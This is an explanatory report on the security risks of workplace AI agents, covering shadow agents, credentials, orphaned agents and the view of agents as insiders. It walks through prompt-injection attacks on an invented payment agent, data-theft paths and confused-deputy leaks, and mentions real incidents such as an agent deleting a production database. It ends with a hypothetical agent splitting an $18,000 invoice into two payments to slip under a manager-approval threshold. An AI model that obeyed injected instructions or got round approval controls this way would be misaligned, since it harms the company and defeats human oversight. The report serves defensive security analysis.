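# Security risks of workplace AI agents: unmanaged agents, insider-style misuse and the evidence for them

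## What workplace AI agents are and what access they hold

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer support questions, manage calendars and monitor network logs. To do this work, an agent needs accounts, passwords or keys for the systems it uses, and those systems will generally accept a valid key from an agent just as they would from an employee. The security debate about workplace agents starts with how far that access extends and whether anyone in the company keeps track of it.

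### One request through the loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a procurement agent that can reach financial systems, email and contract files. An employee could ask such an agent to check a supplier's invoice against the contract and pay it if the two agree.

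Suppose an employee asks an AI system to check a supplier's invoice against the contract and pay it if the amounts agree. A chatbot would reply with advice, leaving the employee to compare the documents and make the payment. In an agent, the program around the model sends it the request and a list of available tools with short descriptions. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as contract search, and gives its inputs, such as the supplier's name. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then calls a tool to fetch the invoice. If the amounts agree, it calls the payment system; if they differ, it may call a tool to email the supplier instead. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary answer instead of a tool call, or when the program stops it, for example to wait for a person's approval.

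The model only produces text, and the program carries out each call to the payment system with whatever credentials somebody has given the agent. Those credentials may allow any payment, not just the one the employee requested. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) represents an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and is exercised through the tools in T. Keeping P at that minimum is called least privilege.

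The minimum access an agent needs is hard to set in advance. Identical requests can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, partly because a model's output is partly random. Tool results also enter the same stream of text as the employee's instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows an instruction hidden in material it reads.

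Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes systems that only look up documents and answer from them. Canale and Soulis define an agent as a system that uses a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both a commercial coding assistant and a homemade script of a few dozen lines meet this definition. *AI Agent Sprawl* (Dimopoulos, 2026), written by the head of information security at the identity company Entrust, uses a broader definition that includes chatbots and scheduled scripts. Two accurate counts of the agents in one company could therefore differ widely.

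### Where agents run

Software developers were early users, and many of their agents run on laptops, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. These agents act with the permissions of the person who started them, so they can usually open the same files and run the same commands. Canale and Soulis say general-purpose desktop agents are now spreading to analysts, marketers and managers.

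Other employees use agents built into office software, often through a chat window in a program the company already uses. Dimopoulos observes that staff can start using such features without installing anything or asking for approval. Employees can also build their own agents in low-code builders, which let people assemble an automation from ready-made blocks with little or no programming. Once the maker schedules such an agent or links it to other services, it can run unattended.

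Agents also run in vendors' clouds. GitHub, for instance, offers a coding agent that edits files and runs tests on remote machines. It leaves no trace on the developer's laptop, so a company that searches only its laptops will miss it. Goel describes a hazard particular to cloud environments, where the machine or container running an agent often holds credentials in its settings that any command from the agent can use. Goel calls this ambient authority, meaning power that a program gets from its surroundings rather than from a grant for the task at hand. An agent working through files from an untrusted source might therefore be able to use the credentials for a company's cloud storage, even though nobody decided that the task required them.

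### The Model Context Protocol

Wherever an agent runs, it needs connections to other systems. Developers can write a separate connector for each system, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. The MCP documentation describes three components. The host is the application the employee uses; it holds the full conversation and enforces rules on consent and security. Servers offer tools or data, such as a search of customer records. The host creates a separate client to handle the connection to each server. Each server receives only the information it needs, not the whole conversation.

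The release notes for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) include a sample request containing the operation (a tool call), the tool ("search"), the input ("otters"), and the name and version of the application making the call. The tool's name also appears in a header, which network equipment can read without parsing the rest of the request. This lets a company put a gateway between its agents and the servers to block calls to certain tools. The application's name in the request is not proof of who is calling. The protocol handles permission mainly through OAuth, a standard that lets a person or company grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

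How much control a company has depends on the set-up. A server can be a remote service or a program on the employee's own machine. Canale and Soulis quote documentation stating that a server of the second kind "runs with your user account permissions". Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a more orderly set-up, in which an administrator authorises a connector once through the company's identity provider (the central service that handles staff logins) and employees inherit access based on their group. Anthropic's directory for its Claude models lists more than 950 servers, and developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. That figure indicates wide use, but it includes repeat and automated installations and doesn't measure the number of agents.

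### How an agent gains access

A system that receives a request must establish which account is asking (authentication) and what that account may do (authorisation). Software usually identifies itself with a key or a token. An API key is a secret string that gives any program presenting it access to a service. The access is often broad, and the key often has no early expiry. A token is a string that a login service issues, commonly with a time limit and a list of permissions. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An account, key or token that software uses to gain access is called a non-human identity.

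The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's own login. An employee gives it a password, a key or a session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser logged in), or starts it on a laptop under the employee's account. Logs then show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, told NIST that this sharing of credentials was the most pressing threat to agent systems, ahead of any novel exploit. It based that ranking on its members' observations across industries, not on a measurement.

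OAuth lets an employee give an agent access without sharing a password. The employee approves the access, and the login service issues a token that lets the agent act on the employee's behalf. Microsoft uses delegated permissions of this kind for assistants that work for a signed-in user. However, Dimopoulos warns that the token often carries all the user's permissions and can remain valid until somebody revokes it.

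A company may instead give the agent a shared service account, which is meant for software and used by several people or programs. Goel describes an agent that helps developers across a whole company and holds one set of enterprise credentials. An employee who has no right to open a certain code repository can get its contents by asking the agent, because the repository, working as designed, checks the agent's account and not the employee's. Goel proposes giving the agent a token limited to the permissions of the person asking, though this requires more machinery to run and leaves the agent less freedom.

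A workload identity belongs to a running program, such as a container in a cloud. SPIFFE, the framework that NIST's staff mention most often for this purpose, issues cryptographic identities to programs, and its companion software SPIRE can check a program before it receives one. These credentials can be short-lived, which suits agents that exist for only a few minutes, and nobody needs to paste a lasting secret into a file. A workload identity does not by itself show which user the program is acting for, and Booth and colleagues list linking an agent to a particular user as a separate piece of work.

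Finally, a company can give the agent its own identity in the directory that lists its staff. In Microsoft's version, the agent has no password and gets its tokens through a "blueprint", a template that many agents can share. A human sponsor is responsible for decisions about the agent's life cycle. An agent that needs a mailbox or calendar can also have a user account, tied one-to-one to its identity. Microsoft advises against using ordinary employee accounts for agents, because sign-in rules designed for people suit them poorly and routine access reviews can wrongly cut them off. Microsoft sells this system, but NIST and the six agencies behind the Australian guidance also recommend a distinct identity for each agent.

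The design of Entra Agent ID moves some of the risk rather than removing it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identities hold the permissions, so a thief who obtains one blueprint's credentials may gain control over every agent that depends on it. Official guidance on agent identity and authorization is unfinished. The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

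### Insiders and shadow IT

Corporate security already used the term "insider threat" for harm that comes through legitimate access. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The formal definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so the harm need not be intentional.

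Security Magazine sorts insider incidents into three categories. A malicious insider abuses access on purpose, like a salesperson who copies the customer list before leaving for a competitor. A careless insider causes damage by mistake, such as by sending a payroll file to the wrong address. A compromised insider is someone whose credentials or device an outsider has taken over. The magazine counts AI agents with delegated privileges as insiders, while CISA's definition refers to persons. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a narrower position than the magazine, writing that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

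Shadow IT is the other established idea. *Shadow IT*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies the term to unknown assets that people use within an organisation for business purposes. Canale and Soulis adopt an academic definition that covers any hardware or software employees use without the IT department's formal consent. The definitions differ on tools that the department knows about but never approved, and on tools that it approved but lost track of. Shadow AI is the same phenomenon with AI tools. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to find out why staff turn to such tools and to offer them secure alternatives.

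### The evidence and the four views

Four kinds of evidence help show how serious these risks are. Surveys can show what managers and staff believe, or are willing to report, about agents in their companies. Telemetry, the data that software and devices record automatically, can show which agents and connections exist on the machines it covers. Incident records can show that a particular failure happened and how. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes news reports of an assistant that altered a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. Experiments can show what agents do under conditions that researchers control. Goel, for example, ran a small test agent 80 times, half of them with defences in place.

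People who use this evidence hold four different views. Security vendors such as Entrust say that unmanaged agents are multiplying faster than companies can bring them under control. An agent is unmanaged if it is missing from the company's inventory or lacks an owner, reviewed permissions or monitoring. Others would treat agents as insiders because they act through access that the company granted. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* attributes this view to Rex Booth, head of information security at the identity company SailPoint. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST argue that many of the problems with agents' access have troubled identity management for decades, and that solutions should build on existing standards. Sceptics argue that published figures, many of them from surveys paid for by companies with an interest in the subject, are too weak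 to support the claims that others base on them.

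## The view that unmanaged agents are multiplying faster than companies can track them

Over the years, companies created logins, service accounts and keys faster than anyone reviewed them, a problem the industry calls identity sprawl. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* extends the idea to agents. Business units create them to solve narrow problems, until there are more agents than the company has listed, assigned to an owner and reviewed. Microsoft thinks security leaders should be able to say how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to and what data they can reach, and that if those answers are unclear, "control does not exist."

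Manish Jain, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, worries less about agents misbehaving than about companies not knowing the agents exist. Jain told CSO Online for *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) that many organisations can't say how many agents they have, where the agents run or what they can access.

Many companies let agents act freely within set limits and call in a person only when the risk rises. That can work, but someone must first set the limits for each agent. An agent that nobody knows about may have no limits, so the safeguard may never start, according to *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that control software limited to registered agents covers only the least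 worrying ones, because their makers followed the rules.

Microsoft's conclusion that control "does not exist" goes too far. An agent that runs under an employee's login can't open files that are closed to the employee, even if the company has no record of the agent. But nobody will review the permissions of an agent they don't know about, or switch it off when its work is done. It is harder to establish that these agents are multiplying faster than companies can find and retire them.

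### From creation to abandonment

An unmanaged agent often starts with an employee who wants to save time. Suppose a sales manager uses a low-code builder to make an agent that summarises customer complaints every Monday. The company already pays for the builder and the manager has access to the complaints, so the manager may not think to ask anyone.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, found several reasons why staff do this. Some participants said that executives' enthusiasm for AI implicitly gave people permission to experiment. Others pointed to old internal systems, including databases from the 1980s, which made outside tools look more capable. One described colleagues using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed. This last case is hard to catch because a search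 for unapproved software would miss it. Jain likewise says that unaccounted-for agents often come from low-code tools the company has approved.

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that employees in many roles, well beyond technical staff, now build agents, and that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents made with Microsoft's low-code tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that survey respondents had most often found previously unknown agents in internal automation environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%).

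At this stage the main danger is to data. The complaints may contain names, addresses and account details, and the agent may send them to a provider with which the company has no contract. ITWeb's *Shadow agents are the autonomous AI threat organisations cannot ignore in 2026* quotes a Google Cloud forecast for 2026 that warns of "invisible, uncontrolled pipelines for sensitive data", but the forecast doesn't include a count of leaks. An unlisted agent also slows the response when something goes wrong, because the security team has to work out what triggered it, which systems it touched and whom to call.

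*Five Primitives* argues that requiring people to register every agent before it runs will fail for agents that exist only for a single task. People will either skip registration or, if it holds them up, run the agent somewhere the company can't see.

Next, the agent gains more permissions. Our sales manager finds the summaries useful and connects the agent to customers' order histories. Later the manager lets it reply to customers by email. Each step is reasonable, but an agent that can both read customer records and send email can now pass those records to outsiders, which neither permission would have allowed alone. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe the general problem that a series of individually authorised steps can add up to something nobody approved. Agents can also hand tasks and credentials to other agents, and each handover makes it less clear who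 is accountable.

Microsoft's remedy for what it calls "silent privilege accumulation" is to have each agent's human sponsor review its permissions and check that the company still needs the agent. Agents without a sponsor tend to keep their permissions. Prakash and Lind (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, describe health systems in which departments build duplicate agents and tool permissions outlast the use that justified them. In a survey covered by ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need, and 52% said that agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, not an audit comparing each agent's permissions with its task. Excess access makes other failures worse,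 because a misread instruction or successful prompt injection that would otherwise only spoil a summary can send emails to customers if the agent has permission to do so.

Then the manager moves to another job and nobody reads the Monday summaries. When an employee leaves, a change in the personnel records can automatically close that person's accounts through a standard called the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). An agent has no leaving date and usually no personnel record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes extending SCIM so that companies can create, change and remove agents' access as they do for staff, and verify that the removal worked. Without such a process, the agent becomes orphaned, meaning that its credentials still work after its purpose or owner has gone.

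Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* gives the example of a pilot agent that a company officially drops but whose identity, MCP server connections and nightly scheduled task stay active for months. The task may keep copying data that nobody reads, or acting on instructions that no longer make sense. Even if the agent does nothing, an attacker who finds its key can use whatever access it still has.

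Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots in data from the security company Token Security had never been used, although their credentials were still active. It adds that an unused agent has no normal pattern of behaviour against which a thief's activity would stand out. But any activity on an idle account is suspicious, so a company that watched the account could easily spot the thief, though companies don't watch accounts they have forgotten. The figure covers only the agents that Token Security can observe, and it doesn't show that anyone misused the credentials.

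A Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests that companies give much less attention to the end of an agent's life than to the beginning. Token Security commissioned the survey, which 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026, according to The Paypers. While 68% said their organisation reviews agents' permissions and 59% said it clearly documents their purpose, only 21% reported a formal process for decommissioning them. Just 19% were highly confident that their organisation fully retires its agents. Token Security sells tools for this problem, which is a reason for caution about the exact percentages. The gap between them is harder to dismiss, because the same people answered all the questions and were willing to describe their companies' other practices favourably. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the backlog of unretired agents "retirement debt", and argues that a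 company is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally took on. Of those surveyed, 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year.

Abandoning an agent can also cause problems for colleagues who rely on it. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 publications and found that unapproved tools often depend on one or a few employees and have little documentation. If another team relies on the complaint summaries, switching off the agent will disrupt that team's work, and with the owner gone there is nobody to ask about it. An IT department that finds such an agent may well leave it running.

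Nobody has yet shown how much harm better retirement of agents would prevent. Prakash and Lind estimated that their scheme for managing agents from creation to removal would cut incident rates by 56–63% compared with no governance. They got this range by simulating three invented healthcare organisations many times with randomly drawn values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The result depends on how effective they assumed each control to be, so it isn't evidence that the controls work.

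### A model of compounding growth

The life cycle explains how unmanaged agents accumulate, but not how fast. Canale and Soulis tried to make the claim about speed precise with a small mathematical model. They count artifacts, the things that agents leave behind, such as scripts, automations, software packages and MCP servers. Only some of these are agents themselves.

The argument starts with ordinary shadow IT, where employees acquire tools that somebody else built. If each user of unapproved tools acquires κ of them a month, and a share δ of the existing tools disappears each month, the total levels off. With N employees all using such tools, it settles at κN/δ, where as many tools disappear as arrive.

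Canale and Soulis argue that agents change this in three ways. Building a small tool becomes nearly free, so people make more of them. An agent can install packages or schedule scripts with its user's rights and without asking the IT department. And some of the artifacts are agentic in turn, so they may create further artifacts with no person involved. They combine these mechanisms in one equation:

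X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in the company in month t.
- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent in that month.
- ρ (rho) is the number of artifacts that each of those employees creates per month with an agent's help.
- δ (delta) is the share of existing artifacts that disappears each month, because the company retires them or because people abandon them.
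- φ (phi) is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic.
- σ (sigma) is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month on its own.

Artifacts therefore reproduce at a rate of σφ per month. If one artifact in five were agentic and each of those created a new artifact every two months, σφ would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10% a month.

If every employee uses an unapproved agent, A(t) equals N, and the equation for x, the number of artifacts per employee, becomes x(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)x(t) + ρ. Canale and Soulis use ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10. They chose these values to illustrate the possible outcomes and did not fit them to data.

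If 15% of artifacts disappear each month (δ = 0.15) and reproduction replaces 10%, the net loss is 5% a month. Each employee also adds half an artifact a month, so the stock levels off at 10 artifacts per employee, where the 5% loss equals the half artifact added. If only 5% disappear each month (δ = 0.05), reproduction exceeds the losses and the stock keeps growing by 5% a month plus half an artifact per employee. As the stock gets larger, the employees' additions make up a smaller share of the growth, so the growth rate falls toward 5% a month, at which the stock doubles about every 14 months.

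The table shows artifacts per employee under both assumptions, for a company that starts with none and has full adoption from the first month.

| Months elapsed | 15% disappear each month | 5% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 24 | 7.1 | 22.3 |
| 36 | 8.4 | 47.9 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 176.8 |

The two columns differ in whether artifacts reproduce faster than they disappear (σφ > δ) or more slowly (σφ < δ). The gap between them is less than a factor of two after one year but very large by the fifth. After the first year, a company with a rough inventory might not be able to tell which path it was on.

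Retirement is only one way to slow growth. In the model, offering approved alternatives lowers A, limiting which programs and MCP servers can run lowers ρ and σ, and a policy on automations lowers φ. Canale and Soulis stress that these other measures are still necessary, because even a stock that settles at 10 per employee is ten times as large as the one in their scenario without agents. They also argue that detection must come first, since a company can't deliberately retire something it hasn't found.

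Canale and Soulis acknowledge the model's limits. It is linear, meaning that each artifact contributes the same amount however many already exist, so once artifacts reproduce faster than they are retired, their number grows exponentially. A real company would run into constraints that the equation omits, such as employees' attention, computing budgets and a shortage of further tasks worth automating. These constraints make it unrealistic to expect the 177 useful scripts per employee that the formula allows.

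The more serious gap is that Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others without a person's involvement. They don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The nearest evidence they cite is an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, which found that tools that make changes, rather than just look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage over that period. This shows that agents increasingly act, but not that what they make goes on to make more.

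If σ is zero, the stock settles at ρ/δ, which is 10 artifacts per employee if 5% disappear each month and about 3.3 if 15% do. Easy creation and slow retirement are therefore enough to produce many unapproved tools. The stronger claim that the stock will outgrow any fixed rate of retirement depends on σ, and nobody currently has a value for it.

The model also counts an artifact as gone once people stop using it, even if its credentials still work, which conflicts with the life cycle described above. Security teams worry about exactly these abandoned agents. The number of artifacts could level off while the number of forgotten credentials that still work kept rising. Measuring the security exposure would require a separate version of δ that counts only credentials that have expired or been revoked.

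In a report that Canale and Soulis cite, the research firm Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Cancellations reduce the number of agents in the model, but in practice a project cancelled without a decommissioning process would add to the number of orphaned agents.

### The precedent of shadow IT

Warnings about unapproved technology outgrowing control are older than agents. *Conceptualizing Shadow IT Integration Drawbacks from a Systemic Viewpoint* (2018) described how self-reinforcing effects entangle unapproved systems so deeply with a business that it can end up locked into them. Klotz and colleagues note that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have, which supports Jain's point about invisibility. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of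 67 studies, puts shadow IT adoption at 30 to 40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, so most of the acceleration it reports is in its projected rise to 75% by 2027.

In the same research, Klotz and colleagues also looked at the benefits of unapproved tools. Of the publications they reviewed, 33% discussed gains in productivity, 25% discussed innovation, and 33% discussed risks to security and privacy. These percentages measure how often researchers discussed each topic, so they don't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm. But based on them, Klotz and colleagues concluded that a complete ban would be unreasonable in most settings, with possible exceptions for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

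A case from an Australian university shows what an organisation might lose through a ban. Behrens (2009), in *Shadow Systems*, interviewed 17 people at Central Queensland University about Webfuse, a web-based system that one faculty had developed for its own teaching. Staff especially liked using it to upload students' results. With the central system, they had to read error reports line by line, sometimes for courses with 2,000 results. A manager in the IT division admitted that Webfuse would probably have been less successful under the division's control, because the division did not prioritise the academics' needs.

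The university's managers worried about what they called the "Hit by a Bus" scenario, in which the one person who understands a system suddenly disappears. The Webfuse team had largely dealt with that risk by keeping the documentation current and making sure that no member had knowledge the others lacked. In August 2003, senior managers ordered parts of Webfuse shut down after hearing that it displayed inaccurate information. The report turned out to be a misunderstanding, and they reversed the order after senior academics protested. When the university later moved Webfuse into the IT division, members of its support team ended up on other projects and the system began to decline. The case shows that bringing a shadow system under central management can destroy what made it useful. But Webfuse is one popular system, studied by somebody who worked at the same university, so we can't infer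 from it how often shadow systems turn out well.

Similar arguments now appear about AI. A viewpoint article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, suggests treating shadow AI as "unsolicited user research", because when dozens of employees use an unapproved tool, the company can learn what its approved tools lack. *Bring AI Out of the Shadows* (2025), a keynote presentation from Jain's own firm, Info-Tech Research Group, similarly treats shadow AI as a sign of untapped talent. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells companies not to shut down the environments where unknown agents appear, because those environments produce legitimate business value as well.

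Neither the people who warn about sprawl nor those who defend experimentation want a ban. Jain argues that there are too many agents to approve each one in advance without halting innovation, and would have companies set initial limits and then monitor agents continuously. Offering staff better official tools, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises, may also help, but a study cited by Klotz and colleagues casts some doubt on this. People in the study who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as non-users did, which suggests that improving it would not have persuaded them to return to it.

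The precedent applies only in part, because an old spreadsheet macro generally sits idle until somebody opens it, whereas an agent on a schedule can keep reading data and sending messages after everyone has forgotten it. The older research also covers decommissioning least, although that is where agents seem to cause the most trouble. Only 3% of the publications in Klotz and colleagues' review dealt with it.

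*Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) used 35 interviews to profile 27 unapproved systems and what organisations did with them once they were found. Some organisations phased the system out and others replaced it. Where they kept it, either the IT department took over or the business unit that had built it went on running it openly. Under this last option, the sales team would keep the complaint agent, but the agent would have a new owner, only the permissions it needs and credentials that expire unless the owner renews them. If someone also monitors what it does, the agent is no longer unmanaged, even though the IT department never took it over.

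## The view that agents should be treated as insiders

An agent listed in the company's inventory and overseen by a careful owner can still do damage, because it works with access the company gave it. Some security leaders therefore want companies to treat agents like employees in sensitive posts, with limited authority and close supervision.

Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told The Register in January 2026 that agents were becoming a major internal risk. SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026) summarizes the interview. According to that summary, Whitmore described a "superuser problem", in which agents gain wide access without proper oversight, and warned of future "doppelganger" agents that approve transactions or contracts for executives. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI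 Economy*, which Whitmore introduces, predicts that attackers will target agents instead of employees, because whoever takes over a trusted agent has "an autonomous insider at their command".

Satya Nadella (2026), the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat models as insider risks whether or not they are malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. His argument starts from how little anyone understands about models. Engineers can usually trace what traditional software does to a particular piece of code, but nobody can yet trace a model's output to particular training data or to settings inside the model.

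The company QA takes the same view in a post on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, but the post is sponsored and isn't ISACA's own position. *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (Pironti, 2026), published in ISACA's journal, treats an incident in which an agent deleted a company's entire production database as a warning about privileged access.

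They argue that many security tools watch for signs of an outsider breaking in, for instance by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in a program. An agent already has access, presents a valid credential and uses each system as the designers intended, so a harmful request can look just like a routine one.

Several proponents of this view also sell products meant to address the risk. Palo Alto Networks predicts wide adoption of a "non-negotiable category of AI governance tools", and sells such tools. In Techzine's *AI agents are the perfect insider*, Helmut Reisinger, who runs the company's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, discusses the danger alongside the firm's AI security module and its $25 billion purchase of the identity company CyberArk. Microsoft sells identities for agents. These commercial interests are a good reason to be careful with the companies' forecasts.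 They matter less for the argument about valid credentials, which anyone can check by following an agent through a task.

### A payment agent and the outsider who steers it

In an invented example, a manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up their contracts and pays each invoice that matches. It logs in through the accounts department's shared service account, which can open every supplier's contract, change the bank details on file, send email and make payments. Payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval.

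This agent could cause a loss in three ways. An outsider could steer it, it could overstep its task because of an error or excessive permissions, or it could pursue its owner's goal in ways the owner would forbid. These roughly match the compromised, careless and malicious insiders that security teams already distinguish, although "malicious" is a poor description of software.

An outsider needs only the agent's email address to steer it. An invoice might arrive with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the record before paying. If the agent complies, it uses its own valid credentials to send the money to the outsider. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) describes instructions and data in an agent's input as "tightly intertwined", which makes a malicious instruction hard to tell from a safe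 one.

An invoice is a request to pay somebody, so the company can't have the agent ignore every request in its incoming email. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose that whenever an agent calls a tool, the system should check who passed authority to the agent and where the content that prompted the call came from. In our example, a manager authorised the agent to pay suppliers, so a system that checked only authority would let the fraudulent payment through. Checking the origin as well would show that the new bank details came from an unverified email. The company could then hold the payment until someone had rung the supplier on a number already on file.

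People fall for this kind of fraud too. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* recounts how an employee of the engineering group Arup transferred $25 million to an attacker posing as the chief financial officer. Ira Winkler of the security company Aisle argued that Arup should have required the real executive to approve the transfer from their own account. Such a rule doesn't depend on the recipient's judgement, so it would protect an AI agent that makes payments just as well.

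### Private data, untrusted input and an outward channel

An outsider who can steer an agent may want information rather than money. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data theft becomes easy when an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that the company trusts, an outsider can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, a hidden instruction could still make it collect every contract price, but the prices would stay inside the company.

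The payment agent has all three, since it reads contracts, receives email from strangers and can reply. Even without email it would have an outward channel, because a bank payment usually carries a free-text reference that the recipient can read. Willison notes that almost any tool that makes a web request can also send data out, including one that only loads an image. Employees can therefore easily overlook the outward channel when they connect tools from different sources through the Model Context Protocol. Each tool may be harmless alone, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

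Willison is sceptical of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that would be inadequate in web security. An attacker who fails can reword the message and send it again. Changing the system's design is more dependable than filtering. The manufacturer could have one program extract only the invoice number and amount from each email and pass them to an agent that never sees the rest of the message. A supplier could still state a false amount, but the comparison with the contract should catch it.

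Willison's rule is about data theft, which is only one of the things an outsider might attempt. An agent with no access to contracts could still follow a planted instruction to pay the wrong account. An agent that reads untrusted input and can make payments or delete things is dangerous even if it has no access to private data.

### Errors, excess permission and borrowed access

The payment agent can also lose money with no attacker involved. A search might return last year's contract, and the agent would pay a price that no longer applies. How much the mistake costs depends on the agent's permissions. If it can pay only suppliers already on file, the wrong amount goes to a known business that can return it, but if it can pay anyone, the money may be unrecoverable. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that a network rule allowing an agent to reach a payment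 system does not restrict which payments it may make. A useful limit also has to cover the payee and the amount.

Excess permission also lets employees get things through an agent that they couldn't get directly, as with the company-wide coding agent Goel describes. If the payment agent can read the contract archive and all staff can ask it about orders, an employee with no access to the archive can find out what a supplier charges.

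Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the classic example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to a file in the directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

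The paper's definition involves a user U, a deputy D and a privilege p, such as reading the contract archive. Priv(U) is the set of privileges that U holds, and Priv(D) is the set that D holds. D is a confused deputy if all of the following are true:

- U lacks the privilege: p ∉ Priv(U).
- D has it: p ∈ Priv(D).
- U sends D a request.
- D exercises p as a consequence of that request.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and attributes the failure to the agent using its own permissions when it should have used the employee's. Goel warns that the consequences are worse if an outsider takes over an employee's account, because the outsider can then ask the agent for material that the employee could not open.

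Goel's remedy, a token limited to the permissions of the person asking, works for questions from staff. But when a supplier's email triggers the agent, no employee has made a request, so there are no employee permissions to set the limit. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem because the agent acts on text from an untrusted source with the authority of the person it works for.

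Steps that the company permits individually can also together cause a leak. Say a supplier asks why the manufacturer disputes its price. The agent opens the supplier's contract, compares it with similar contracts and writes a helpful reply that quotes them. The company allows the agent to read contracts, summarise documents and email suppliers, so every step passes its check, and the supplier learns what its competitors charge. Goel calls this a composition risk. To prevent it, a control would have to track that the reply contains material from other suppliers' contracts and block the reply for that reason.

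Payments can add up in the same way. Thirty payments of $10,000 in one afternoon come to $300,000, and none needs a manager's approval. The manufacturer therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main remaining gaps.

### Forbidden means to a permitted goal

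Now suppose the manager tells the payment agent to pay all outstanding invoices by the end of the month, to avoid late fees. One invoice is for $18,000, and the manager goes on holiday without approving it. The agent pays it in two instalments of $9,000. It did what the manager asked, but it got around an approval requirement that the manager would have wanted it to respect. No outsider interfered, and the agent didn't misread anything.

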